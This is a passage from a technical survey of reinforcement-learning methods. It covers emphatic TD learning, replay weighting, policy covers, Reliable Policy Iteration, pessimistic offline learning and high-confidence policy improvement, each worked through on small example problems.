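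A fixed distribution helps with oscillation. In the oscillating problem, evaluation with complete returns gives left the value 3ρ and right the value 1 + ρ. If ρ comes from a fixed behaviour policy, these values no longer change when the greedy policy changes. If the behaviour policy goes right 40% of the time, left gets 1.2 and right gets 1.4, so the agent settles on right. If it goes right 60% of the time, the values are 1.8 and 1.6, so the agent settles on left, which is worse even though the behaviour policy was better.

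Maei and colleagues call their setting latent learning because the agent learns a policy but does not act on it. Young and Sutton see this as a serious limit, since the fixed behaviour policy can restrict the agent's performance. An on-policy agent can use each improvement to reach new states. Maei and colleagues expect their result to extend to a behaviour policy that changes slowly and keeps exploring, but do not prove it.

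### Emphatic weighting

Emphatic temporal-difference learning keeps a single parameter vector and adjusts the size of each update. In the one-step version, the agent maintains a number F, the follow-on trace:

F ← γ × (previous action's probability ratio) × F + i(s)

θ ← θ + η × (current action's probability ratio) × F δ φ(s)

The designer sets the interest i(s) according to how much accuracy in state s matters. The probability ratio is the same as above, π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), and equals 1 in on-policy learning. F also carries forward the interest of earlier states, which suits bootstrapping because an error in one state's estimate enters the targets of the states before it. *Provably Convergent Two-Timescale Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Function Approximation* (2019) describes emphasis as a generalisation of the density ratio in which the user can choose the interest.

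Sutton and colleagues prove that the average update is stable for linear approximation with off-policy data. Let m(s) be the average emphasis on state s, including how often the data contain it, and let d(s) be its frequency in the data. The rule for F implies

m(s′) = d(s′) i(s′) + γ Σ_s m(s) p_π(s′|s)

where p_π(s′|s) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the target policy. A state that often supplies targets for others therefore always gets a correspondingly large weight. This makes the matrix of the average update positive definite if every state has some interest, so very large parameters shrink. Convergence with probability 1 needs a longer argument, which Yu supplied.

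The earlier two-state chain, where equal sampling makes the single parameter θ diverge, is a simple illustration. With γ = 0.99 and an interest of 1 in both states, the emphasis is 0.5 for state 1 and 99.5 for state 2. The average change in θ is then proportional to

0.5 × 0.98θ − 99.5 × 0.04θ = −3.49θ

so θ shrinks towards the correct value of zero.

Individual runs can be unreliable even when the average is stable. If γ = 0.99 and the probability ratio is 2 or 0 with equal chance, the average of the follow-on trace F approaches 100, but the average of F² grows without limit, by a factor of about 1.96 per step. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) noted that the trace can have infinite variance and proposed using an estimate of its expected value instead. *Truncated Emphatic Temporal Difference Methods for Prediction and Control* (2021) still described finding a theoretically grounded way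 to reduce this variance as an open problem.

The variance may also explain why two reports about Baird's counterexample seem to conflict. *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?* (Gu, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2019) cites successful convergence on it, while *Provably Convergent Two-Timescale Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Function Approximation* quotes Sutton and Barto's statement, in their textbook, that consistent experimental results are nearly impossible to get. Both can be true if the average update converges but sampled updates vary too much. Learning the emphasis with a second approximator avoids the noisy trace, but the simplest way to do this can diverge for the same reason that off-policy temporal-difference learning can.

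*A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (2017) points out that emphasis changes the updates even in on-policy learning. Gu and colleagues tested this case on problems where conventional methods do badly. In a chain of 50 states whose values depend on a single weight, one-step temporal-difference learning found almost the negative of the weight that complete returns give, while the emphatic version found a reasonable one. On Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, the emphatic method evaluated a fixed policy faster and more accurately at λ = 0, but its advantage shrank as λ rose. Gu and colleagues also tried choosing actions with emphatic estimates, but the results had problems and they reserved judgement, so the favourable evidence covers evaluation but not the loop of evaluation and greedification.

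In the worst-case problem, the follow-on trace moves weight in the wrong direction. Without discounting and with an interest of 1 everywhere, F is 1 in A, 2 in B or C, and 3 in D or E. If the agent goes each way half the time, B and C each have a share of only 0.4, and left's lead grows from 2 to about 2.3. A different interest can raise one share above one half, but not both, because the two shares never add up to more than 1. This limit holds because F in D equals F in B plus the interest of D, so D always has at least as much emphasis as B, and E likewise has at least as much as C.

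With λ = 1, the method uses complete returns and the emphasis equals the interest, so the designer can weight B and C directly. If the agent goes each way half the time, B and C need more than twice the interest of D and E. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 visits its less preferred path in only one episode in 40, so the interest has to be about 20 times as high. If it visits that path once in 1,000 episodes, the factor is about 500. Emphasis can solve the problem, but only with complete returns, enough exploration and a designer who knows in advance which states matter.

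### Replay weighting

Deep Q-networks draw their training data from a replay memory, so the sampling rule determines how much each transition's error counts. DisCor, which Kumar, Gupta and Levine proposed in 2020, gives more weight to transitions whose one-step targets are probably accurate. A second network estimates how much error has accumulated in the value of the next state, and the weight falls exponentially with this estimate. This is meant to keep the Q-network from fitting wrong targets and passing on their errors.

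This makes the worst-case problem worse. The targets for D and E are exact because the episode ends there, while those for B and C contain shared estimates. If the method puts all the weight on D and E, then a = b = 0, the shared values are 3 and −1, and left leads by 4. No other weighting gives left a larger lead. The targets for D and E are accurate, but fitting them exactly gives B and C values that belong to D and E.

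The wider value networks that Fu and colleagues studied in 2025 address this interference through the approximator instead of the weights.

### Van Roy's bound for the policy's own visits

So far, weighting by the current policy's visits has looked like the source of the trouble. Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, proved that it can also be a large advantage. He considered fixed points of approximate value iteration with state aggregation. Let e be the smallest largest error with which the aggregation can represent the optimal values. The loss of the greedy policy is then at most

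- 4γe/(1 − γ)² from any state, if the weights are chosen in advance and every group has some weight,
- 2γe/(1 − γ) on average over the states it visits, if the weights are its own long-run visits and every group contains a visited state.

For γ = 0.99, these bounds are 39,600e and 198e. The first is on the worst-case loss over states and the second is on the average loss, but the difference between the two kinds of loss becomes unimportant as γ approaches 1 if every state can be reached from every other.

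In the proof, the improvement comes from weighting by the policy's long-run visits. Each shared value is a weighted average of its targets, so the fit preserves the overall weighted average. With these weights, the average estimate over those visits equals the policy's true average value. The estimates can overstate the policy's value in some states, but not on average. Weights chosen in advance don't guarantee this, and an agent may keep acting on the same overestimate at every step.

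Van Roy gives a many-state example in which uniform weights do badly. Odd-numbered states share one value and even-numbered states share another. State 1 has no cost, and the agent essentially stays there. In state 2, the agent can move to state 1 at no cost or stay and incur a positive cost. The remaining odd states each have a single cost of 2 and lead to state 1, while the remaining even states each have a single reward of 2 and lead to state 2.

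With uniform weights and γ = 0.9, the many states that the agent almost never visits dominate both estimates. Each group's target includes the group's own estimate, so a single cost of 2 is counted as if it recurred at every step, for a total of 20. The even group likewise seems to be worth 20. The agent will therefore pay a fee of up to 36 per step to stay in state 2. If the weights instead match how often the agent visits each state, states 1 and 2 dominate, both estimates are close to zero, and the agent moves to state 1. Uniform weighting is therefore not a general remedy.

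The worst-case problem is consistent with these bounds because they depend on what the approximator can represent, not on the on-policy error. Suppose that every episode restarts in A and performance is the average reward per step. Van Roy's bound is then twice the smallest maximum error the approximator can achieve in the states' relative values, plus a small term for exploration. Relative values measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. In the worst-case problem, the relative values of B and E differ by 11/3, so the error is at least 11/6 and the bound allows a loss of about 3.67 per step. The actual loss is 2/3. In the scaled version, where going right is worth M, the loss is M/3 and the bound is 4M/3 + 1. Both grow with M, while the on-policy error stays at zero.

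The weighting in the better bound is circular because the weights and the policy determine each other. Van Roy notes in *TD(0) Leads to Better Policies than Approximate Value Iteration* that this weighting gives the same fixed points as one-step temporal-difference learning. If the policy explores smoothly, such a fixed point always exists and the bound is only slightly larger, but in 2006 no known algorithm was guaranteed to reach one in a broad class of problems. His results also leave open whether the bound extends to linear approximation in general, or to values of λ above zero.

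### Policy covers

A policy's own visits can only be useful if it reaches the important states. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, give an algorithm that widens the visited states as it learns. Its policy cover is the collection of all policies from earlier rounds, and it draws training states from their average visits. Each round works as follows:

1. Use the data from the cover to find state-action pairs whose features are rare, and give each of them a bonus of 1/(1 − γ).
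2. Draw state-action pairs from the cover, follow the current policy from each, and record the complete return, including bonuses.
3. Fit a linear critic to these returns minus the immediate bonus.
4. In well-covered states, multiply each action's probability by e^(η × estimated value) and rescale. Elsewhere, choose at random among the actions with a bonus.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then add the best resulting policy to the cover.

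The guarantee compares the final policy with any policy the designer chooses, such as the optimal one. Let t be the transfer error, which is the mean squared error of the best critic for the cover's data when it predicts values in the states that the comparison policy visits. For a problem with N actions, the final policy's loss against the comparison policy is at most

a chosen tolerance + √(2Nt)/(1 − γ)

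The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the inverse of the tolerance, with 1/(1 − γ), and with a measure of the features' effective dimension. Unlike guarantees that assume a small concentrability coefficient, this one doesn't require the agent to start with well-spread data.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a version with neural networks on a task with two combination locks. The agent's first action selects a lock, and at every later step nine of ten actions lead to a dead end. Correct moves also carry a small penalty, and one lock ends in a larger reward than the other. These are the success rates over 20 runs:

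| Length of the locks | PPO | PPO with an exploration bonus | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 55% | 100% |

PPO with the bonus often reached the end of one lock, but its policy then became nearly deterministic and stopped exploring the other. PC-PG avoids this because it keeps the old policies in its cover. The experiment is good evidence that a cover helps exploration, but it does not test what happens when states with different values have to share an estimate.

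In the worst-case problem, PC-PG chooses correctly if the two actions in A have separate estimates. Once both paths are covered and the bonuses have disappeared, the complete returns with γ = 0.9 are 0.09 for left and 1.53 for right. The shared estimates for the later states are still wrong. The decision in A does not use them, but they enter the transfer error, so the guarantee is much weaker than the actual result. If the cover goes each way half the time, the bound allows a loss of about 12.

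PC-PG succeeds because its critic puts weight directly on the two quantities that the decision compares and fits them to returns that contain no shared estimate, not because its coverage is wide. Suppose the same agent instead learns shared state values from complete returns and compares B with C. Without discounting, left leads by 1 for every cover, because B and D still have equal weight, as do C and E. If the agent keeps separate action values in A but learns them from one-step targets, the shared error re-enters through the targets and left again has the higher estimate.

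## Cautious value estimates and testing before adoption

Reweighting changes which errors count, but an estimate can still be too high. In the worst-case problem, an agent that always goes right abandons this optimal policy because it estimates B's value as 3 when the true value is 0. A learner could avoid such mistakes by keeping its estimates low wherever it is unsure, or it could leave the estimates unchanged and adopt a new policy only after that policy's measured return passes a test.

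The word "conservative" has two meanings here. Conservative policy iteration changes the policy in small steps, whatever the value estimates are, while Conservative Q-Learning keeps value estimates low but may still change the policy completely in one round.

### Estimates that never exceed the true values

Reliable Policy Iteration (RPI), which Eshwar and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference, keeps ordinary greedification and changes the evaluation step. For an action-value estimate f and a policy π, let T_π f be the one-step target:

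(T_π f)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) f(s′, a′)

Let f_k be the estimate from the previous round. Among all functions that the approximator can represent, RPI picks the one farthest from f_k that satisfies

f_k ≤ f ≤ T_π f

in every state and for every action. The constraints also cover states that the policy never visits, so the learner needs the transition probabilities and has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole state space.

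The right-hand inequality keeps the estimates from exceeding the true values q_π. If f is at most T_π f, each further application of T_π raises the result or leaves it unchanged, and repeated application converges to q_π, so f is at most q_π. The left-hand inequality keeps the estimates from falling, so every permitted f lies between f_k and q_π. RPI selects the permitted function farthest from f_k because, when the distance is a weighted sum of absolute differences, that function is also the closest to q_π.

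The constraints always have a solution. The greedy policy's targets are at least as high as the old policy's, so an estimate that satisfies the constraints in one round also satisfies them in the next. The first estimate must also satisfy f ≤ T_π f, which a learner can ensure by subtracting a large enough constant from any initial guess.

The estimates therefore rise or stay the same in every round and converge to a limit f∞. The loss of the final policy, measured in action values, is at most

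largest gap between T f∞ and f∞ / (1 − γ)

where T uses the greedy policy. If the approximator can still raise all estimates slightly at the limit, this gap is zero for at least one state-action pair. That is a weak condition, since the gap can be large everywhere else. With a table, RPI becomes exact policy iteration.

In exact policy iteration, the true values of successive policies never fall, but in RPI only the estimates never fall. The true value of a policy can drop between rounds, though not below the estimate, as Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge. Their claim in the same paper that RPI fully restores the classical guarantees of policy iteration is therefore too strong.

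### RPI on the five-state problems

Eshwar and colleagues did not test RPI on these problems, so the results below are new calculations from RPI's constraints. The theorem requires a discount factor below 1. It also bounds action values, and the choice in A affects only the values of actions that lead to A. Every episode therefore starts in an extra state S, which leads to A with no reward.

Let x again be the shared value of B and E, and y the shared value of C and D. The constraint for D is y ≤ −1, because the episode ends there with a reward of −1. The constraint for B is x ≤ 1 + γy, so x is at most 1 − γ. The constraints for C and E then hold automatically. RPI raises both values to their limits, so going left looks better than going right for every γ, whatever policy the agent started with.

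With γ = 0.9, the always-right policy has a true value of 1.38 from S, but RPI estimates it at −0.81. After one round the agent goes left, and the estimate and the true value are both 0.08, so the agent has lost 94% of its return. Every part of the theorem still holds, because the estimate went up and the new policy is worth more than the old estimate. The largest gap is 2.9, in E, so the theorem allows a loss of up to 29. The actual loss is about 1.3.

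Greedification makes the wrong decision because it compares two lower bounds that are not equally tight. A shared value cannot exceed the true value of the worst state in its group. B is the worst state in its group, so its estimate of 0.1 is exact. C shares its value with D, a worse state, so its estimate is −1 although its true value is 1.7.

The same constraints give these values for all three problems with γ = 0.9:

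| Problem | B and E share | C and D share | Greedy action in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −10 | −10 | Tie |
| Two fixed points | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| Worst case | 0.1 | −1 | Left |

With a fixed tie-breaking rule, RPI stops the oscillation, but the rule then determines which policy the agent gets. In the oscillating problem, the true values of these states lie between −0.1 and 3, so a lower bound of −10 is almost uninformative. The bound is this low because the constraints cap each shared value at −1 plus 0.9 times the other.

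An example by Eshwar and colleagues shows that the constraints can also protect a good policy. In each of two states, the agent can stay for a reward of −1 per step, or jump for a reward of −2 into a third state, where it receives −10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, always staying is worth −10 and jumping is worth −92. The approximator has one free parameter, p. It assigns the value p to staying and 2p + 15 to both jumping and the third state.

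Ordinary evaluation of the staying policy gives p = −10, which is exact for the visited states. Jumping then appears to be worth −5, so the agent jumps. RPI starts from p = −57.5. It cannot raise p without violating the third state's constraint, and it cannot lower p because its estimates are not allowed to fall. RPI therefore keeps its estimates of −57.5 for staying and −100 for jumping, and the agent stays. Eshwar and colleagues describe this lack of change as a drawback accepted in exchange for reliability. In this example, however, staying ranks above jumping for every p that satisfies the constraints. In the worst-case problem, the highest permitted estimates rank the actions in the wrong order.

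### Low estimates combined with small steps

Conservative RPI (CRPI) combines this evaluation with the mixing step of conservative policy iteration, where α is the greedy policy's share. Eshwar and colleagues extend the performance-difference lemma to estimates that satisfy RPI's constraints, which gives the bound

new return − estimated old return ≥ αγG/(1 − γ) − α²γ²WS/(2(1 − γ)²) + gap

The symbols have these meanings:

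- G is the average estimated advantage of the greedy policy in the states that the old policy's actions lead to.
- W measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in those states.
- S is the spread of the estimated advantages.
- The last term is the average gap between T_π f and f at the start of an episode.

CRPI chooses the α that maximises this bound, or a somewhat tighter version of it, capped at 1. Unlike the bound for conservative policy iteration, this one remains valid with approximate values. But the left side compares against the estimate of the old return, not the old return itself.

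In the worst-case problem with γ = 0.9, the optimal α is 1/(18ρ), where ρ is the current probability of going right. Each round lowers ρ by 1/18, so an agent that starts by always going right always goes left after 18 rounds. CRPI thus reaches the same policy as RPI, but more slowly. In the first round, the bound guarantees a return at least 0.025 above the estimate of −0.81, but the true return falls from 1.38 to 1.31, and it falls by the same amount in each later round.

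A further theorem gives a rate of convergence, assuming that the best permitted estimate is always within e of the true values and that every policy along the way visits each state-action pair of the optimal policy with a frequency of at least Δ. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/k over k rounds, until it reaches a level of order √e. The constants are large. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.1, guaranteeing a loss below 1 requires almost three million rounds and an e below about 0.0000004. With e = 0.01, the guaranteed level is about 170, while no policy can earn more than 10.

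### Experiments with RPI

Eshwar and colleagues first tested the algorithms on an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders. Each unit cost 5 to buy, sold for 10, and cost 1 to store if unsold. The approximator had 75 random features for 2,500 state-action pairs. Over 100 runs, RPI had the best average final return and learned fastest. Conservative and safe policy iteration estimated their policies' returns more accurately but ended with worse policies. CRPI was competitive, but its results varied more between runs.

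The second test was a chain of 50 states with rewards in only two of them. RPI again did best on average, although according to the paper's introduction CRPI often found better final policies there. This test is weaker evidence about approximation, because the learner had 90 features for 100 state-action pairs. Eshwar and colleagues also drew ten sets of features and reported each algorithm's results on its best set, so the comparison shows what each method can do under favourable conditions.

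For simulated robots in the physics program MuJoCo, they changed the critic of DDPG, an actor-critic method for continuous actions. The new critic minimises the usual squared error plus a penalty whenever an estimate exceeds its one-step target. These are the average final returns over five runs, with standard deviations:

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with RPI's critic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
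| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

The improvement on Walker2d is clear. On Ant, the spread is nearly three times the difference between the averages. The theorem does not cover this version, because it drops the rule against falling estimates and adjusts the penalty so that only about 75% of the sampled estimates stay within their upper limit.

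To test the effect of network size, Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart with two-layer networks of different widths. The highest possible discounted return was about 99.3. The average final returns over ten runs were:

| Units per layer | DQN | Double DQN | PPO | DQN with RPI's critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42.4 | 21.6 | 89.8 | 85.4 |
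| 32 | 52.3 | 57.7 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| 256 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 99.3 | 98.9 |

With eight units, both ordinary deep Q-networks first learned a reasonable policy and then lost more than half of their peak return. Their estimates often exceeded the highest possible return, while RPI's critic kept its estimates below the true returns. This is good evidence that low estimates prevent a common kind of collapse, but PPO did equally well without low estimates. On a second balancing task, TD3, an actor-critic that takes the lower of two critics' estimates, also underestimated its returns. It reached a final score of 100 at every network size but needed two to three times as many steps as RPI to solve the task.

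### Pessimism with a fixed set of records

In offline learning, the agent cannot try an action to find out whether its estimated value is too high, so pessimistic methods lower uncertain estimates. Conservative Q-Learning adds a term to the usual training error that lowers the values of actions not in the data and raises those of recorded actions. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, if the policy changes slowly enough, the learned values do not overestimate each new policy's expected return.

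*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the size of the underestimate when there is no approximation error. Apart from a factor that the designer sets, it is

Σ_a ( π(a|s) − π_b(a|s) )² / π_b(a|s)

where π_b is the policy that produced the records. For a policy that always takes one action, this equals 1/p − 1, where p is the share of that action in the records. If the records contain the best action 90% of the time, the underestimate is 0.11, but if they contain it 10% of the time, it is 9. A good policy can therefore look bad merely because the records are diverse. In two simulated walking tasks, the paper found that Conservative Q-Learning did worse as the share of random actions in the records increased. The records then also contain fewer expert actions, so pessimism may not be the only cause.

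Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that too much pessimism can prevent a learner from finding good policies. Their method does not lower each estimate separately. It works as follows:

1. For a given policy, measure how far each candidate value function violates the policy's Bellman equation on the records.
2. Keep every candidate whose violation is within a tolerance.
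3. Score the policy by the lowest starting value among the remaining candidates.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

A value function that is low in one state must usually also be low in the states that lead to it, so the candidates cannot be as low as possible in every state at once. With linear approximation and few actions, the method needs fewer samples than an earlier penalty-based method, by a factor proportional to the number of features. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from preferences between recorded episodes, still uses the method as its base algorithm.

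A typical guarantee for pessimistic methods compares the learned policy with any policy that the records cover. The learned policy's shortfall is at most a statistical error multiplied by a concentrability coefficient for the comparison policy alone. The learner therefore does nearly as well as an optimal policy if the records cover one, but it has no guarantee of matching better policies if they cover only poor ones. The guarantee for Xie and colleagues' method also requires Bellman completeness, which the worst-case problem lacks.

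### What a penalty does in the worst-case problem

If the records in the undiscounted worst-case problem come from an agent that always goes right, the shared values are 3 for B and 2 for C. The learner keeps the optimal policy if it subtracts more than 1 from the estimate of B, which is not in the records, because right then looks better. If the records come from an agent that always goes left, B is worth 0 and C seems to be worth −1. C is now the state without records, so a penalty lowers its estimate further and the learner keeps going left, which is the worst policy. Pessimism therefore preserves the starting policy in both cases.

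More data can remove the protection. Suppose the agent goes right in 97.5% of episodes, and the penalty for a state is 3 divided by the square root of its number of visits. After 100 episodes, the penalties are about 1.9 for B and 0.3 for C. The difference is larger than left's false lead of 1, so right looks better. After 1,000 episodes, the penalties are about 0.6 and 0.1, and the difference is too small to offset that lead. The learner switches to the worse policy at about 250 episodes. The penalty shrinks with more data because it allows for random error, but the error from sharing a value does not shrink.

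Bellman-consistent pessimism behaves the same way. If the records contain only the right path, they do not constrain the value of going left in A, so the learner assigns it the lowest possible value and goes right. If both paths appear equally often and the tolerance is small, the only remaining candidate gives B and E the value 2 and C and D the value 0. The learner then goes left, even though its records show the complete outcome of both paths.

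A learner with a large state space cannot count visits to each state, so it computes its penalty from features. For linear approximation, the usual form is

β √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the feature vector, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the records plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. With state aggregation, the penalty for a state is roughly β divided by the square root of the number of visits to its whole group. This penalty misses B. In n episodes that all go right, the agent visits E n times and C n times, so both groups appear equally well covered and both get the same penalty. Left keeps its lead of 1 for every β. Changing the share of left episodes makes no difference, because every episode visits each group exactly once.

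The features can therefore keep the penalty from reflecting missing data, just as they keep the evaluation from detecting the error. Separate estimates for each time step would avoid this here, because the agent reaches B before E. Pessimistic value iteration, which *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) analyses, uses such separate estimates. A learner with one value function for all time steps, which is normal in long or endless tasks, lacks this protection.

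### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Baseline bootstrapping restricts changes to the policy instead of making the value estimates cautious. The name is unrelated to bootstrapped value targets. The learner counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. If a pair's count is below a threshold, the learner copies the probability that the old policy, called the baseline, gives to that action. It distributes the remaining probability greedily among the actions with enough records. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

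Suppose the baseline goes right 97.5% of the time, the threshold is 10, and there are 100 episodes. Left occurs two or three times, which is below the threshold, so its probability stays at 2.5% and right keeps the rest. The return stays at 1.95, even if the learner's value for left is badly wrong. With 1,000 episodes, left occurs about 25 times, so the learner may choose freely. The proof assumes that the values come from a table-based model estimated from the records. Those values would correctly favour right, but shared values would make the agent always go left.

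A second version of the method may lower the probability of a rarely recorded action if its estimate is poor, but can never raise it. Both versions restrict the discovery of better actions. For example, if the baseline goes left 97.5% of the time, the probability of going right cannot rise above 2.5% until the records contain that action ten times, which takes about 400 episodes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used this threshold of 10 in its experiments because it seemed the best compromise. The paper's variant, which replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a gradual one, was safer and performed better on average.

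### High-confidence policy improvement

All these methods trust a value estimate at some point. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, base the decision on complete returns instead. The user chooses a minimum return J₀, for example that of the current policy, and a permitted error probability δ. The method then works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
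2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy.
3. Multiply the return of each test episode by the candidate's probability of taking the recorded actions, divided by the old policy's probability of taking them.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound for the average of these weighted returns.
5. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least J₀, and otherwise report that there is no solution.

If the old policy could have taken every action that the candidate takes, the weighted returns have the candidate's true return as their average. With Student's t-test, the condition for adopting it is

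average − t × standard deviation / √n ≥ J₀

where n is the number of test episodes and t is about 1.65 for δ = 5% and large n. The separate test set is necessary because testing several candidates on the same data increases the chance of a lucky pass. With two candidates, the error probability can already reach 2δ.

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways to compute the lower bound. They drew samples from a skewed distribution that resembles weighted returns, and allowed an error rate of 5%:

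| Method | Extra assumption | Error rate with 20 to 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | Zero in all trials |
| Student's t-test | The sample average is normally distributed | Low at first, then close to 5% |
| Bootstrap with 2,000 resamples | The samples represent the true distribution | About 5% throughout |

The first method, the concentration inequality, is the only one with a strict guarantee, but it needs more data. In the worst-case problem, with returns rescaled so that left earns 0 and right earns 1, suppose the agent goes left 97.5% of the time and the candidate always goes right. An episode that goes right then has a weight of 40, and all others have a weight of 0. On average, the candidate passes the t-test at δ = 5% with about 110 test episodes, but the concentration inequality needs about 870. The t-test result is less trustworthy because only about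 three of the 110 episodes go right, too few for the normal approximation.

The number of episodes needed to test a candidate policy grows exponentially with the number of decisions per episode if the candidate differs from the old policy at every decision. Suppose the old policy takes each of the candidate's ten actions with probability ½, and the candidate earns 1 and has to beat 0.5. The t-test then needs about 11,000 episodes. Conservative policy iteration needs far more with its theoretical step sizes. In a small grid world, Thomas and colleagues found that it needed more episodes for a single policy change than their plots covered.

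Repeating the procedure adds to the risk. The original paper bounded the chance of at least one error over k rounds by 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping it at 5% over 20 rounds requires δ = 0.25% in each round.

### Testing by running the policy

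If a trial run is safe, the designer can test the new policy by running it instead of reweighting old episodes. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) does this during training. One copy of the policy keeps learning, and it replaces the adopted copy only if its measured returns are significantly higher by Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. If the new policy raises the mean return by a tenth of the returns' standard deviation, a 5% test needs about 1,240 episodes of each policy to detect the improvement 80% of the time.

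A designer who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look good will falsely declare the new policy better more often than the test's nominal error rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) proposes STEP, a sequential test that allows early stopping while controlling the probability of this error. STEP can also stop with the conclusion that the new policy is no better.

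*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) tests the difference between the new policy and the baseline on separate data and divides δ by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and δ = 5%, this raises the critical value from 1.65 to 2.58, so the test needs about two and a half times as much data. The paper compares its method with two variants of high-confidence policy improvement on synthetic data, and it counts failures to improve separately from mistaken changes for the worse. The separate counts are useful because a method that never changes the policy avoids all mistaken changes but also never improves on the baseline.

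These tests supply the guarantee that approximate policy iteration lacks in the worst-case problem. If the agent starts with always right, greedification produces always left, the test rejects it, and the return stays at 2. The guarantee holds for any approximator, but only with probability 1 − δ and only if the environment doesn't change after the test. An average return also gives little information about rare disasters. If a policy fails catastrophically once in 1,000 episodes, a test of 300 episodes has a 74% chance of including no failures.

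A test also cannot improve the proposals. If the agent starts with the policy of always going left, approximate policy iteration proposes that policy in every round, so the designer never tests the one that goes right. Thomas and colleagues avoid this by using weighted returns to search for candidates as well as to test them, so their complete method can find the better policy once the records contain enough episodes that go right.

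## Changing what is learned: returns, rankings and compatible choices

A test can reject a bad policy, but approximate policy iteration will keep producing the same one as long as it learns the same quantities. In the worst-case problem, it learns the value of every visited state, although the choice in A depends only on whether B or C has the higher value. Some methods therefore learn differences between values, or use observed returns to adjust the policy directly. Others still estimate ordinary values but discard estimates that rely on combinations of actions no representable policy can take.

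### Accurate values in the wrong order

*Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) uses two states worth 10 and 5 to show that more accurate value estimates can lead to a worse choice. Estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5, but they rank the states correctly, so an agent that acts on them goes to the better state. If the estimates are 7 and 8, each is off by only 3, but the agent goes to the worse state because the ranking is reversed.

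Their main example also has two states, A and B. One action leads to A with probability 0.8 and to B otherwise, and the other does the reverse. The agent gets a reward of 1 for moving from B to B and nothing otherwise, so it should always aim for B. The approximator has a single weight w and gives A the value 2w and B the value w. Any negative w represents the optimal policy, because A then has the lower estimate.

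Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy and γ is 0.5. It spends 80% of its time in B, and the true values are 0.64 for A and 1.44 for B. TD(1), which is temporal-difference learning with complete returns, minimises the visit-weighted squared error, so w converges to

(0.2 × 2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1.44) / (0.2 × 4 + 0.8) = 0.88

This is positive, so A now has the higher estimated value. In Weaver and Baxter's run, w started at −10, where the greedy policy is optimal, and learning raised it above zero. If the agent then follows the new estimates and always aims for A, the true values become 0.04 and 0.24, and the best w is about 0.03. Since w is still positive, the agent keeps this worse policy, and its average reward per step falls from 0.64 to 0.04. As in the worst-case problem, the only fixed point is the worse of the two representable policies, but here the evaluation error is not zero because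 no single w fits both values.

A milder version of this effect occurs in backgammon. Weaver and Baxter used self-play to train many networks, each with 209 inputs and no hidden layer, and tested them against a fixed opponent. In about half of the runs, the share of games won rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered to about 80%.

To test whether the estimates improved as play got worse, they took a network from such a decline and trained a copy on its games. They estimated the copy's error on 2,000 positions by playing each one out 200 times. The error first rose and then fell by half, while the copy's play continued to get worse. Over the whole run, its share of wins dropped from 46% to 30%. This is good evidence that lower value error can accompany worse play in a real game. But the self-play runs recovered, so the experiment does not show that training ends at a bad policy.

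### Learning differences between alternatives

Weaver and Baxter's remedy, STD(λ), applies when every state has at most two possible successors, which they call siblings. It learns how much better one sibling is than the other. For a move from s to s′, its temporal-difference error is

r + γ[V(s′) − V(sibling of s′)] − [V(s) − V(sibling of s)]

Each update then changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the siblings' features. In the two-state problem this leads to the optimal policy from every starting weight:

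| | A | B | Preferred state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values under the optimal policy | 0.64 | 1.44 | B |
| TD(1) estimates | 1.76 | 0.88 | A |
| STD(λ) estimates | −1.96 | −0.98 | B |

Only the STD(λ) estimates give the right decision, although their visit-weighted squared error is about twelve times that of the TD(1) estimates.

The method does not learn the true difference, because an agent that moves to one sibling does not observe the return from the other. With λ = 1, the target for V(i) − V(j) is

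p × v(i) − (1 − p) × v(j)

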